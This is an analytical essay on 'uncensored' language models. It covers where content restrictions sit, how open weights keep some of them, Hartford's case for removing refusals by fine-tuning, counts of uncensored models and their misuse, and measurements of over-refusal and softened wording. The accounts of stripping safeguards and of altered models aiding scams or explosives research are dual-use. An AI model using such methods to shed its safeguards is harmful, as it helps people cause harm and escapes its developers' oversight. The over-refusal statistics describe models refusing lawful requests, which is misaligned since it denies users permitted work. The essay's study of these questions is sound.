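# Whether a Fully Uncensored Generative Model Can Exist, and Who Gets Access to Less Filtered Ones

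## Where content restrictions sit in a generative model

A generative model is a computer system that learns from existing text, images or other data and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are generative models for text. The companies that build these models also limit their output. For example, the chatbots usually refuse to give bomb-making instructions. People who find these limits too tight use the term "uncensored" for models that answer requests that others refuse.

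There are three competing views of fully uncensored generative models. One is that they already exist as free downloads. Another is that every model keeps some restriction from its data, its training or the way a company deploys it. The third is that the practical question is who may use the less filtered versions of powerful models. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where the restrictions are. They can be in six places, and lifting a restriction in one leaves the other five unchanged.

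A novelist might ask a chatbot to write a murder scene for her crime novel, told from the killer's point of view, with the violence described explicitly. The request is harmless, but it is sensitive enough that several of the six layers could interfere with it. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford complained that many models refuse to help with novels whose characters rape, torture and murder.

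### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole continuation y, consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

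The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely, which makes others less likely because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.

Suppose that, given the novelist's request, a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to continuations that write the scene in full, 0.25 to tamer versions and 0.05 to refusals. Further training on examples of refusal might change these probabilities to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The model could still write the full scene, but would do so less often.

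A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Unlike training, which changes p, it leaves the 0.70 unchanged and stops the scene before it reaches the novelist. Let b(x, y) be 1 when the classifier blocks y and 0 when it lets y through. The novelist then receives y with probability p(y | x) × (1 − b(x, y)), and a notice of refusal the rest of the time.

### Restrictions inside the weights

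Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a model gains its capabilities more or less indiscriminately during this stage, and later training only draws them out in a usable form. The earliest place to restrict content is therefore the choice of training data. Rathi and Radford note that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering at this point.

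Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights with medical tokens hidden, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest models scored at about chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing effort to reach the same poor level on medical text. When whole documents were removed instead of single tokens, that fraction was only about one thirtieth. The models were small, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

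*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, describes training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Models trained with the best filters scored close to chance on about 1,200 questions testing background knowledge for such threats. But when the researchers put the relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore lowered p(y | x) much less when x already contained the answer than when x was a bare question.

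A gap in the training data does not make a model refuse. If a developer had somehow removed violence from the training text, the novelist's model would attempt the murder scene and write it badly. She is unlikely to have this problem. EleutherAI says that filtering seems to work for biological risk but not for toxic language, and a murder scene looks more like toxic language. EleutherAI could find the biological documents it wanted to remove with a list of some 6,000 specialised terms, but it is hard to see what list would pick out the violence in novels, newspapers and history books.

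Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the novelist's request, it might produce the scene, three more requests in the same style, or a page of writing advice. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on conversations, with fixed markers (the chat template) showing who is speaking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, explains that a language model can continue any input, but that OpenAI has trained its own to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

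Refusals enter at this stage. According to Hartford, if the example conversations contain refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Many early open models learned to refuse from ChatGPT, because their makers had built the examples from its answers.

A developer can teach finer distinctions than yes and no. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority:

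- Root rules bind everyone, and no message can override them.
- System rules can vary, but only OpenAI can vary them.
- Developer instructions come from the companies and programmers who build products on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way to context alone.

The rule against extreme gore sits at the system level and has exceptions, including one for artistic contexts. On paper, the novelist can have her scene, though she can't lift the rule itself. If the killer builds a bomb, a root rule also applies. The model may describe the explosion and the fear, but it may not give working instructions, even in fiction.

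Hartford's complaint concerned early open models such as Vicuna and WizardLM, so it is weak evidence about current ones. A written exception is also weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the model can still refuse a scene that its developer meant to allow. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully follow its rules.

### Restrictions around the model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules describe the model and "not the entire product", which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. These additional layers matter most for a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's servers, because the provider handles every request and answer.

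The easiest thing a provider can add is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's words and usually hidden from her. If s stands for these instructions, the model computes p(y | s, x). The instructions change the probabilities without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps begin every conversation this way. The same prompts do not apply to its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model.

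Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to these instructions, found that the version for Claude Fable 5.1 has a long new section forbidding song lyrics, in whole or in part, unless the song first appeared before 1929 (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). So if the novelist's killer sings along to a newer song on the radio, the app should refuse to write the lyrics, whether or not it writes the killing. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others.

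Companies that build on a hosted model add their own instructions. The maker of a children's homework app might tell the model to keep violence out of every answer. OpenAI ranks such instructions above the user's, so the novelist would get nothing graphic from the app, even though the same model wrote her scene elsewhere.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent classifier design from Anthropic researchers. A first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers the main model computes internally while it produces an answer. The probe does not alter the model's weights. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. It looks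 for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does not target the novelist's kind of writing.

Anthropic's wider set of classifiers comes closer to covering the novelist's scene. *Refusals and fallback*, the company's guide for software developers, lists four named grounds for a block: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A fifth category covers everything else in the usage policy. Fictional violence is not a named ground, but the fifth category could in principle include it, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any category except reasoning extraction. The classifiers can block an answer before it starts or partway through. If the developer has set up a fallback, another Claude model then takes over the request, so the novelist may get her scene from a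 model she did not choose.

A block by a safety classifier can be hard to tell from a refusal by the model itself. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two, but both reach the developer's software under the label "refusal", and only an accompanying field identifies the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has the safety classifiers and Mythos 5, which only a limited group may use, does not.

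Terms of use set conditions for the customer without changing p or b. The provider can enforce them by monitoring use and closing accounts. If the novelist's provider considered her scene a breach, it could act against her even after the model had written the whole scene. Terms can also shape the technical layers. The classifier category for competing AI models exists because Anthropic's commercial terms restrict such work, so its purpose is more to limit competitors than to prevent harm.

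Law is the outermost layer, and it often works through the others. Willison doubts that the ban on lyrics was a coincidence, since it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, but Anthropic has not confirmed a connection in the prompt. The role of law is clearer in the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July, according to a notice in Claude's instructions that Willison (2026) reproduced. During those weeks, a novelist who relied on Fable 5 could not use it to write any scene, whether or not the scene was violent.

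### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their safeguards. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests and to rank instructions by their source. It also attached a licence and a usage policy. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so the novelist could run it on a good laptop.

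The model on her laptop keeps the effects of the data filter and the refusal training, because those effects are in the weights. OpenAI's classifiers, monitoring and hidden instructions stay on its servers, and the company tells businesses that they may have to rebuild such protections themselves. It also acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release, and that determined attackers could train the refusals away. Training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

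| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | Does it survive when someone downloads the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pretraining data | Decides which text the model learns from | The developer, before training; later, anyone who trains the model on the missing material | Yes |
| Post-training | Makes some replies likelier, refusals among them | The developer; after release, anyone who fine-tunes the model | Yes, as a default that the new holder can alter |
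| Hidden instructions | Put text ahead of the user's request | The provider, and companies that build on its model | No; whoever runs the model writes new ones or none |
| Classifiers | Block requests or answers, or send them to another model | The provider | No, unless the new operator installs one |
| Terms of use | Set conditions, with loss of access as a penalty | The provider or the owner of the licence | The conditions do; the power to cut off access does not |
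| Law | Binds developers, providers and users | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Yes, but no provider is left to enforce it request by request |

### Four meanings of "fully uncensored"

With this many layers, "fully uncensored" can mean at least four things.

1. The model never refuses. For every request x, refusals have a total probability of zero, or one too small to matter. Testers can only estimate this, by counting refusals over some list of requests.
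2. Nothing outside the model blocks its answers. In the notation above, b(x, y) = 0 for every request and every answer.
3. No one has deliberately lowered the probability of certain content. Refusal training violates this condition, and so does quieter steering. A model that agreed to every request but always moved the murder offstage would satisfy meaning 1 and fail meaning 3.
4. No one has deliberately withheld knowledge from the model. The test here is what the developer removed from the training data, whatever the model does when someone asks.

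Whether a fully uncensored model can exist depends on which of these meanings a person has in mind. EleutherAI illustrates the difference between meanings 1 and 4 with the example of a model that never refuses but is little help to a bomb-maker because it never learned how to make a bomb.

Meanings 3 and 4 are more closely related. Removing knowledge about a subject makes accurate text on that subject less likely, so a model that fails meaning 4 will normally fail meaning 3 as well, but a model can fail meaning 3 without failing meaning 4. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that, besides filtering, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss to about half their size. That probably made some biological content less likely, but much of the knowledge may have survived in the remaining half. Both meanings also depend on the word "deliberately".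 Lacking a fact that nobody ever wrote down does not count against a model, but a fact lost when a developer discarded badly written web pages is harder to classify.

The novelist's downloaded copy of gpt-oss meets meaning 2 completely if she adds no filter of her own. It fails meanings 1 and 3 because OpenAI trained it to refuse. It also fails meaning 4 because OpenAI removed biological data from its training set, though she could write many crime novels without noticing the gap. Mythos 5 comes closer to meeting meaning 2 than Fable 5 does, because Anthropic left off the safety classifiers. A buyer can't tell from this how often the model itself refuses or what Anthropic kept out of its training data.

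## The case that uncensored models already exist

The view that uncensored models already exist starts from free downloads that answer what ChatGPT declines. In 2023 Hartford released several of them under the name WizardLM-Uncensored, and in May of that year he published his essay in their defence. To make these models, he took the ChatGPT answers behind the original WizardLM, removed as many refusals and biased answers as he could find, and trained a base model on the rest. Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* comes with a notice that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for whatever they do with it. (Quixi AI is a group that Hartford founded.)

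Hartford thinks it is good for a popular public chatbot to resist dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's choices "pretty good" for general purposes. But he thinks uncensored models should exist as well, and he gives four reasons.

### A model for every group

Hartford uses "alignment" to mean the values and limits that a model learns in training. In his view, the alignment that early open models inherited from ChatGPT reflects American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He writes that no single alignment is correct for everyone, since there are other countries and factions within each, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own model.

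There is decent evidence that refusals follow political lines. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight leading models. Some prompts asked for arguments behind a position and others asked for a Facebook post promoting it. Only the two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, refused any of the requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

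Western models have a similar problem. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not run, asked ten models for political criticism of authorities in ten places. *Top AI Models Are Less Critical Of Repressive Regimes* (NDTV, July 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about the others. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press) reports that Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump but declined to write one against the king of Thailand. The board could not determine the cause. Its results support Hartford's general point better than his diagnosis, since a bias towards American culture would not obviously make a model refuse to criticize a Thai king.

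An extremist faction is also an interest group, and it is hard to see why it deserves a model. Hartford published this objection himself, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, after prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue against his essay. When he prompted it to argue the other side, its response was that extremists are a matter for law enforcement. That answer works when extremists publish something or attack someone, but less well when they prepare in private on a computer that nobody monitors. The argument from plurality is a good case for many models with different rules, but a much weaker one for a model with no rules.

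Another difficulty is who decides which answers are biased. A reader asked Hartford this under his essay, and suggested that removing one bias might just replace it with another. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, the reporter asked two of Hartford's models why some races supposedly have lower IQs. One answered that there was some evidence for the claim and the other that no valid evidence supported it, so at most one of them can have been unbiased on the question.

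### Uses that refusals block

Hartford's second argument is that refusals get in the way of lawful work and play. Besides novels with evil characters, he mentions erotic role-play, research and curiosity. He says that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one.

Other users make the same complaint. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied more than 120 discussions held between March 2023 and January 2025 on a forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members called the filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They used uncensored models for horror stories and for erotic role-play, which they defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Forum members have already chosen to run their own models, so their complaints are weak evidence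 of how common the problem is among ordinary users.

The Future of Free Speech offers something closer to a measurement. In August and September 2025 the share of its prompts that models answered ranged from 53% for Alibaba's model to 100% for xAI's Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered every request for arguments but only 58% of the requests for Facebook posts. So lawful requests did meet refusals, and quite often. But the think tank had run a smaller version of the test in February 2024, and the trend since then favours Hartford's opponents:

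| Company | Share of prompts answered, February 2024 | Share answered, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% |

The two sets of prompts differed, and the researchers sent each prompt only once, in English. All the prompts were political, so the results are not direct evidence about murder scenes. Still, improvements of this size suggest that companies can reduce needless refusals without eliminating all refusals.

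The main objection is that removing refusals is indiscriminate. The same downloaded model can write a novelist's murder scene and help someone else with a bomb. An alternative is to ask the companies to draw the line better. Hartford's side can reply that the companies would still decide what to refuse. They may refuse lawful uses such as erotica to protect their reputation, and they can later tighten any rule they loosen. This reply is fair for fiction and politics but much weaker for bomb-making, where few people think the line is in the wrong place.

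Curiosity is the hardest of Hartford's cases. He is right that wondering how to build a bomb is different from building one, but the curious person and the bomber can type the same question, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. Defenders of uncensored models answer that a search engine can't either. But a list of search results doesn't tell a lonely person that his plan is a great idea, while some altered models cheerfully encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that this encouragement concerned him more than the information did, in a May 2026 report that Michigan Public carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

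### The owner's right to decide

Hartford's bluntest argument is from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so a model on his own machine should answer his questions without arguing. Quixi AI lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, which echoes the American right to bear arms.

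GPT-4's rebuttal was that a toaster, unlike AI, has no far-reaching effects on society. In the defence that followed, GPT-4 compared models to cars, which people may drive even though some drive dangerously, because the law holds bad drivers to account. I think this comparison hurts the argument, because governments license drivers and register cars before anyone has an accident. Hartford's own example of a knife supports his argument better, because in most places an adult can buy a kitchen knife without a licence. Whether a given model is more like a knife or a car depends on what the model can do, and can't be settled by ownership alone.

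Even a complete right to alter one's own model would not include a right to distribute the result. Hartford published his altered WizardLM weights, so he also needs the premise that sharing is a right or that it does little harm. The person who downloads a model also owns less than the toaster comparison suggests, because she owns the computer but uses the weights under a licence. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 98 open uncensored models behind a group of web applications. The licences of 25 of these models restricted commercial use.

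The argument also doesn't work against a hosted model, because the provider owns the computer it runs on. If owners may decide what their machines do, so may OpenAI. Hartford seems content with this, given what he says about public chatbots.

### A starting point for other people's rules

Hartford's last argument, an engineering one, is that alignment should be composable, meaning that people can add whichever rules they prefer to a shared starting model. He says this requires a starting model that follows instructions and has no alignment of its own. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media, adding that it should be left to whoever runs the service. His examples were Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A.

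Suppose a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood each want a chatbot that answers questions about abortion, but they want different answers. If the model they start from refuses to discuss abortion, both have to undo the refusal before they can add their own answers. With an uncensored model like Hartford's, they can skip that step.

Hartford overstates his case, though, when he writes that without an unaligned model there is nothing to build alignment on. Base models have had no refusal training, several were public when he wrote, and he built his own models from one. The charity could do the same, using examples it wrote or chose itself. Hartford's best reply is that the charity would first have to teach the base model to follow instructions, which takes data, skill and rented computers. Even Hartford had outside help with this kind of work, since the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz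 paid for the computing power behind one of his later projects, according to 404 Media. So an uncensored assistant saves other developers a good deal of work, but they could do without it.

The composability argument also justifies less than the others. It supports giving the model to developers who will add rules before the public sees it, but it gives no reason for the public to use the unfinished version.

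### How many there are

Hartford's essay linked to four models. The AI security company 10a Labs has since tried to count all the uncensored models on the largest public site for sharing models. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026, covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

The researchers searched the site for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything from 15 known makers of such models. This gave them 17,727 candidate entries. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates into five groups:

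- 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which need less memory to run
- 547 merges of several models
- 178 malicious datasets
- 5,367 false positives, or 30.3% of the candidates

At least 1,055 people or groups had made the originals, and 61% had published only one. Makers produced about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new program automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Of all the entries, 41% were models with three to eight billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The count therefore consists mostly of small models that don't rival the strongest commercial ones.

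These figures show that many people publish models under this description, but they don't measure how the models behave. 10a Labs counted entries on a website rather than distinct sets of weights, and GPT-5 sorted the entries without a human check. Makers who put "uncensored" in a model's title may be wrong about it, and the search may miss models whose makers removed refusals without mentioning it.

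Two quantities would help here. Precision is the share of the counted models that really belong in the count, and recall is the share of all such models that the count managed to find. They are related to the true number as follows:

true number = number counted × precision ÷ recall

10a Labs measured neither precision nor recall, so its count of 3,471 originals supports a claim of "thousands" but not an exact figure. A hypothetical precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.80 would imply a true number of about 3,900, while a precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.95 would imply about 2,900.

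Lin and colleagues got their number differently. The site held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them all on one machine, at ten minutes or more each, would take more than 13 years. The researchers instead collected 17,104 models that looked relevant and mapped which models and data each had been built from. They started with 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and the same number with documented safety training. A machine-learning system then used these links and the models' descriptions to infer the status of the rest. For example, it would probably class a model as uncensored if its maker had trained it on a collection of harmful text, even if its description did not mention restrictions.

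The researchers counted 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. They tested 84 of these with harmful questions and judged them all to be uncensored, although on average the models still declined about 30% of requests. This check is an advantage over the 10a Labs count, but 84 is a small sample.

The larger total does not mean that Lin and colleagues found three times as many originals:

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
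|---|---|---|
| What counts as uncensored | Lacks proper safeguards, for whatever reason | Someone deliberately removed the safeguards |
| Compressed models | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018, including merges |
| Applications found | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

Without the compressed models, the two counts are fairly close. They also overlap in time and cover the same site, so adding them together would be a mistake.

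The difference in definition matters more. The most downloaded model in the count by Lin and colleagues, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI. It was released without moderation, so nobody had to uncensor it. If such models count as uncensored, then uncensored models are older and far more ordinary than the label suggests, and their existence did not depend on Hartford's work. Excluding them would mean that whether a model is uncensored depends on its history as well as its behavior.

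### What people do with them

10a Labs searched a large code-sharing site and found 1,643 programs that run on uncensored models, recommend them or use them by default. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each. GPT-5, which again did the sorting, classed 411 programs (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

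There was no third group for harmless programs, so being in the 75% does not make a program suspicious. The malicious group is also broad. Besides hacking, fraud and malware, it includes content that "specifically exploits" the lack of safeguards, which might cover a program for very violent fiction. The 6% that Lin and colleagues report has a similar problem. Two security professionals reviewed the programs by hand and judged most benign. The 14 they called malicious were all for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play and storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. Hartford would defend at least some of these as legitimate uses. The two percentages therefore depend heavily on what each team thinks people should be allowed to write.

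Neither study counted users, so an application that nobody runs counts as much as a popular one. According to NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public, better evidence is scarce because these models run on people's own computers, where the developers can't see what anyone asks. NPR's own evidence was anecdotal. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with altered models. A participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a program that removes refusals. The head of an AI security company, however, said that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

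The developer of the refusal-removing program told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent, an argument that is not in Hartford's essay. The worry is serious, but freely downloadable models address it only if they are about as capable as the models the powerful have. Michigan Public cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Most of the models in the 10a Labs count are probably further behind, since so many are small.

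### Restriction as refusal

Hartford told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model", and that he was only separating the alignment from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The view that uncensored models already exist depends on the idea that removing a model's refusals makes all of this information available. "Fully uncensored" here has the first of the four senses set out earlier, a model that never refuses.

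Even in that sense, the label is slightly exaggerated. When 404 Media's reporter asked one of Hartford's later models about suicide methods, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, and answered only when he insisted. When asked for a plan to round up Jews, the model explained why the request was wrong before partly complying.

The claim is harder to support under the other senses of "uncensored." A base model may lack information that its developer left out of the training data, and removing the refusals from gpt-oss would not restore the biology left out of its training data. Subtler steering can also survive the removal of refusals. After Hartford deleted the refusals he could find, the remaining examples still came from ChatGPT and had its tone and habits of emphasis. According to Lin and colleagues, the scripts used to make several datasets of this kind search for stock refusal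 phrases. Such scripts would catch an apology from an AI language model but miss a pattern such as stories that always keep murders offstage.

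## The case that every model keeps some restriction

According to the second of the three views, every model keeps some restriction even if it never refuses, including the ones that Hartford and others release as uncensored. The argument has three premises:

1. A model learns from text that somebody selected.
2. The selection makes some content less likely than it would otherwise have been.
3. Removing the model's refusals does not reverse this.

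If all three are true, an uncensored model has lost one restriction and kept another.

No model is trained on everything ever written, and developers often consider potential harm when choosing what to include. In one set of experiments, Anthropic used a classifier to score pretraining documents for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Changing the threshold traded safety against usefulness.

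Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes filtering training data repeatedly. A model trained on filtered text would filter that text again, and a model trained on the result would do the same, until the latest model approved of everything in its own training data. If each round removes a share r of the remaining harmful documents, a share (1 − r)ⁿ survives n rounds. With an illustrative r of 0.6, three rounds would leave 6.4%. Young proposes this as a safety measure, but it could also entrench a developer's first judgment about what is harmful, because each filter would be a model trained on what the previous filter let through.

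The second premise is true of some subjects and doubtful for others. It fits the medical and biological experiments described earlier, in which filtered models did about as badly as guessing. But *Synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero* (2026) reports that filtering toxic documents out of the training data did not make a model significantly safer, even though the filter caught a large majority of them. So anyone making this argument has to show that selecting the data changed what the model writes, not just that somebody selected it.

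The third premise can be put in the notation used earlier. Let r now be the total probability of a refusal. If someone removes the refusals cleanly and shares out their probability in proportion, every other reply y ends up with

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) ÷ (1 − r)

Removing refusals raises the probability of every remaining reply by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. In the invented example of the novelist, training left probabilities of 0.10 for the full murder scene, 0.30 for tamer versions and 0.60 for refusals. Without the refusals, the full scene has a probability of 0.25 and the tamer versions 0.75. The novelist now always gets an answer, but it is still three times as likely to be a tamer version as the full scene.

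In practice, fine-tuning rarely changes only whether a model refuses. The examples that teach it not to refuse may also teach it to write more violently or more blandly. The third premise therefore has to be tested by measurement, which the website Morgin.ai attempted in a piece published in April 2026.

### The flinch test

The test's pseudonymous author, llmmadness, explains in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation* that it grew out of a failed betting scheme. llmmadness planned to fine-tune an uncensored model on the words of Karoline Leavitt, Donald Trump's press secretary, simulate her future briefings, and bet on which words she would use. But the model kept replacing her charged words with softer ones, no matter how much it was fine-tuned.

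Morgin.ai's article, *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*, calls this softening the "flinch", the gap between the probability one would expect a charged word to have and the probability the model gives it. The test used more than 1,100 charged words in 4,442 contexts. The words fell into six categories, which included slurs, sexual words and words hostile to China, America or Europe. According to the benchmark's description on GitHub, each context was meant to make the charged word the obvious next one.

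Morgin.ai compared seven pretrained models from five laboratories. It gave each model the beginning of a sentence, rather than a request, and measured the probability the model assigned to a charged word. It then compared this with the probability expected from models trained on open data with little filtering. The gaps, which it calls flinch, are converted into a score from 0, for no flinch, to 100.

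Suppose the novelist's chapter contains the words "The cellar floor was slick with". The probabilities below are invented:

| Next word | Lightly filtered model | Heavily filtered model | Heavily filtered model, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| water | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| any other word | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The heavily filtered model is four times less likely to write "blood". If a passage has five such places and the gap is the same at each, the model is 4⁵, or 1,024, times less likely to choose the charged word every time. The real figure would probably be smaller, because one mention of blood makes further mentions more likely. The last two columns are identical because an unfinished sentence contains no request to refuse, so removing refusals has no effect.

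Morgin.ai measured how much one model softened its wording (the "flinch") before and after someone had removed its refusals. The model softened its wording slightly more afterwards. A slight change in a single model could be chance, so this doesn't show that removing refusals increases the flinch. But if softened wording were just a milder form of refusal, removing refusals should have reduced it.

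### Problems with the baseline

The article defines the flinch using the probability that a word deserves "on pure fluency grounds". On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a reader asked what that probability could be. No sentence has a single correct next word. The article's opening example was "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", where the expected word was "deportation" and a fine-tuned model preferred "financial". "Financial" is ungrammatical in the full sentence, but this type of language model predicts from only the words before the blank, and "the family faces immediate financial" could easily continue with "hardship". Another reader tried the full sentence on Claude Opus 4.7, which suggested "eviction", a word that fits and is not a euphemism.

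Morgin.ai could drop the idea of a deserved probability and still compare models. If one model gives "deportation" a quarter of the probability that another does after the same text, the difference is real whatever the correct probability is. But that difference alone doesn't show which model is restricted, or whether either is. The models may also differ in size, age and training method, any of which could shift the probabilities.

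One reader suggested a good control, running the test on the names of foods. If "cauliflower" and "burrito" also scored well above 0, part of the flinch would have nothing to do with charged words. The benchmark is public, so anyone with some programming skill could try this.

People also chose what went into the comparison corpus. Morgin.ai used the Pile, a large open collection of text, as the best available source for models that don't flinch, but its creators decided which books, websites and code to include. A score of 0 therefore means that a model is like one trained on the Pile, not that it is unrestricted. This is a problem for the score, but it helps the argument that the score was meant to support. If even the least filtered corpus reflects somebody's choices, the first premise is true of every model.

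The objection about rarity is more serious. As one reader put it, a model that has seen little smut or hate speech can't write it at full strength just because it no longer refuses. The flinch test gives the same score whether a word is rare in the training data because a developer removed it or because the developer chose encyclopedias and textbooks for their quality and the word seldom appears in them.

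Defenders of the second view can correctly reply that the novelist gets the same bland chapter either way. That is all she needs to know to decide whether a model will suit her, but it doesn't show that anything was suppressed. To show that, somebody would have to compare two models that differ only in the filter, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, or produce the developer's records of what it removed and why.

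Finally, the test was not peer reviewed, and its author is anonymous. Publishing the benchmark is valuable because it lets others check the results, but it doesn't replace an actual check. The general idea is better supported than the scores. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, starts from the position that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. If so, patterns of caution may also be hard to remove, though this doesn't necessarily follow. The flinch test's evidence is suggestive, and someone should repeat the test with food words.

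### Refusals that come from the data

Base models like the one Hartford started from have had no refusal training, but they still refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving 100 harmful requests to three fairly small base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's LLaMA 1. On average they refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the assistants built from them. According to a summary of the post, both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock openings such as "I cannot", and expected to have missed some.

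An obvious explanation for these refusals is that the web now contains many ChatGPT transcripts. A model trained to predict web text will learn that assistants often apologize and decline when they receive a harmful request. This could explain why Qwen's and Gemma's refusals resembled a chatbot's. In both models, the researchers also found that refusals depended on the same internal signal as in the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

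LLaMA 1 is harder to explain because it refused about half of the harmful requests even though Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT came out. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many were what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand or not to know how. One of the researchers later guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are simply very common online.

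Readers of the post suggested two other explanations. One was that the training data differs from raw web text, according to the developers' reports. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and Alibaba used its existing Qwen models to filter and write some of the training data for Qwen2, the successor to the model in the experiment. The other was that the word "assistant" accounts for much of the refusal. Assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions, and a model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman".

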